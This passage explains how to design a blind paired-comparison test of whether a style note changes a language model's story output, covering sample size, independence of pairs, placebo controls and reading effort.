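The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With 194 pairs, the reader would have to choose the note's passage about 111 times, or 57 percent of the time, for the result to count as evidence of an effect.

Far fewer pairs would be nearly useless for detecting an effect this small. A reader who picked the note's passage in 12 of 20 pairs would also have a 60 percent rate, but guessing does at least that well about a quarter of the time. Stronger effects need fewer pairs, and about 20 would be enough if readers preferred the note's passage 80 percent of the time. The alien-tag test in *Story Parameters* was informative with only fifteen untagged passages for the same reason. If aliens had still had an 18 percent chance of appearing in each passage, there would have been only about a one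 in twenty chance that none of the fifteen contained them.

The pairs must also be independent. Regenerating one scene with Mara 194 times would show only how the note affects that scene, and the note might have no effect on a comedy. Consecutive passages from one story aren't independent either, because each affects the next. The reader also must not be able to guess which passage was generated with the note, so the writer should check whether the model has copied any of the note into the story.

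The test would be more useful if the reader also chose the better-written passage in each pair, which might reveal a side effect such as choppy sentences. The writer could also compare the note with a placebo, such as an equally long note about something irrelevant, instead of with no note. If both notes made passages more tense, the words "tense, sensory" would not be the reason.

At 150 tokens a passage, the basic test requires reading about 44,000 words, the length of a short novel. Ten players could share this by judging about 20 pairs each.
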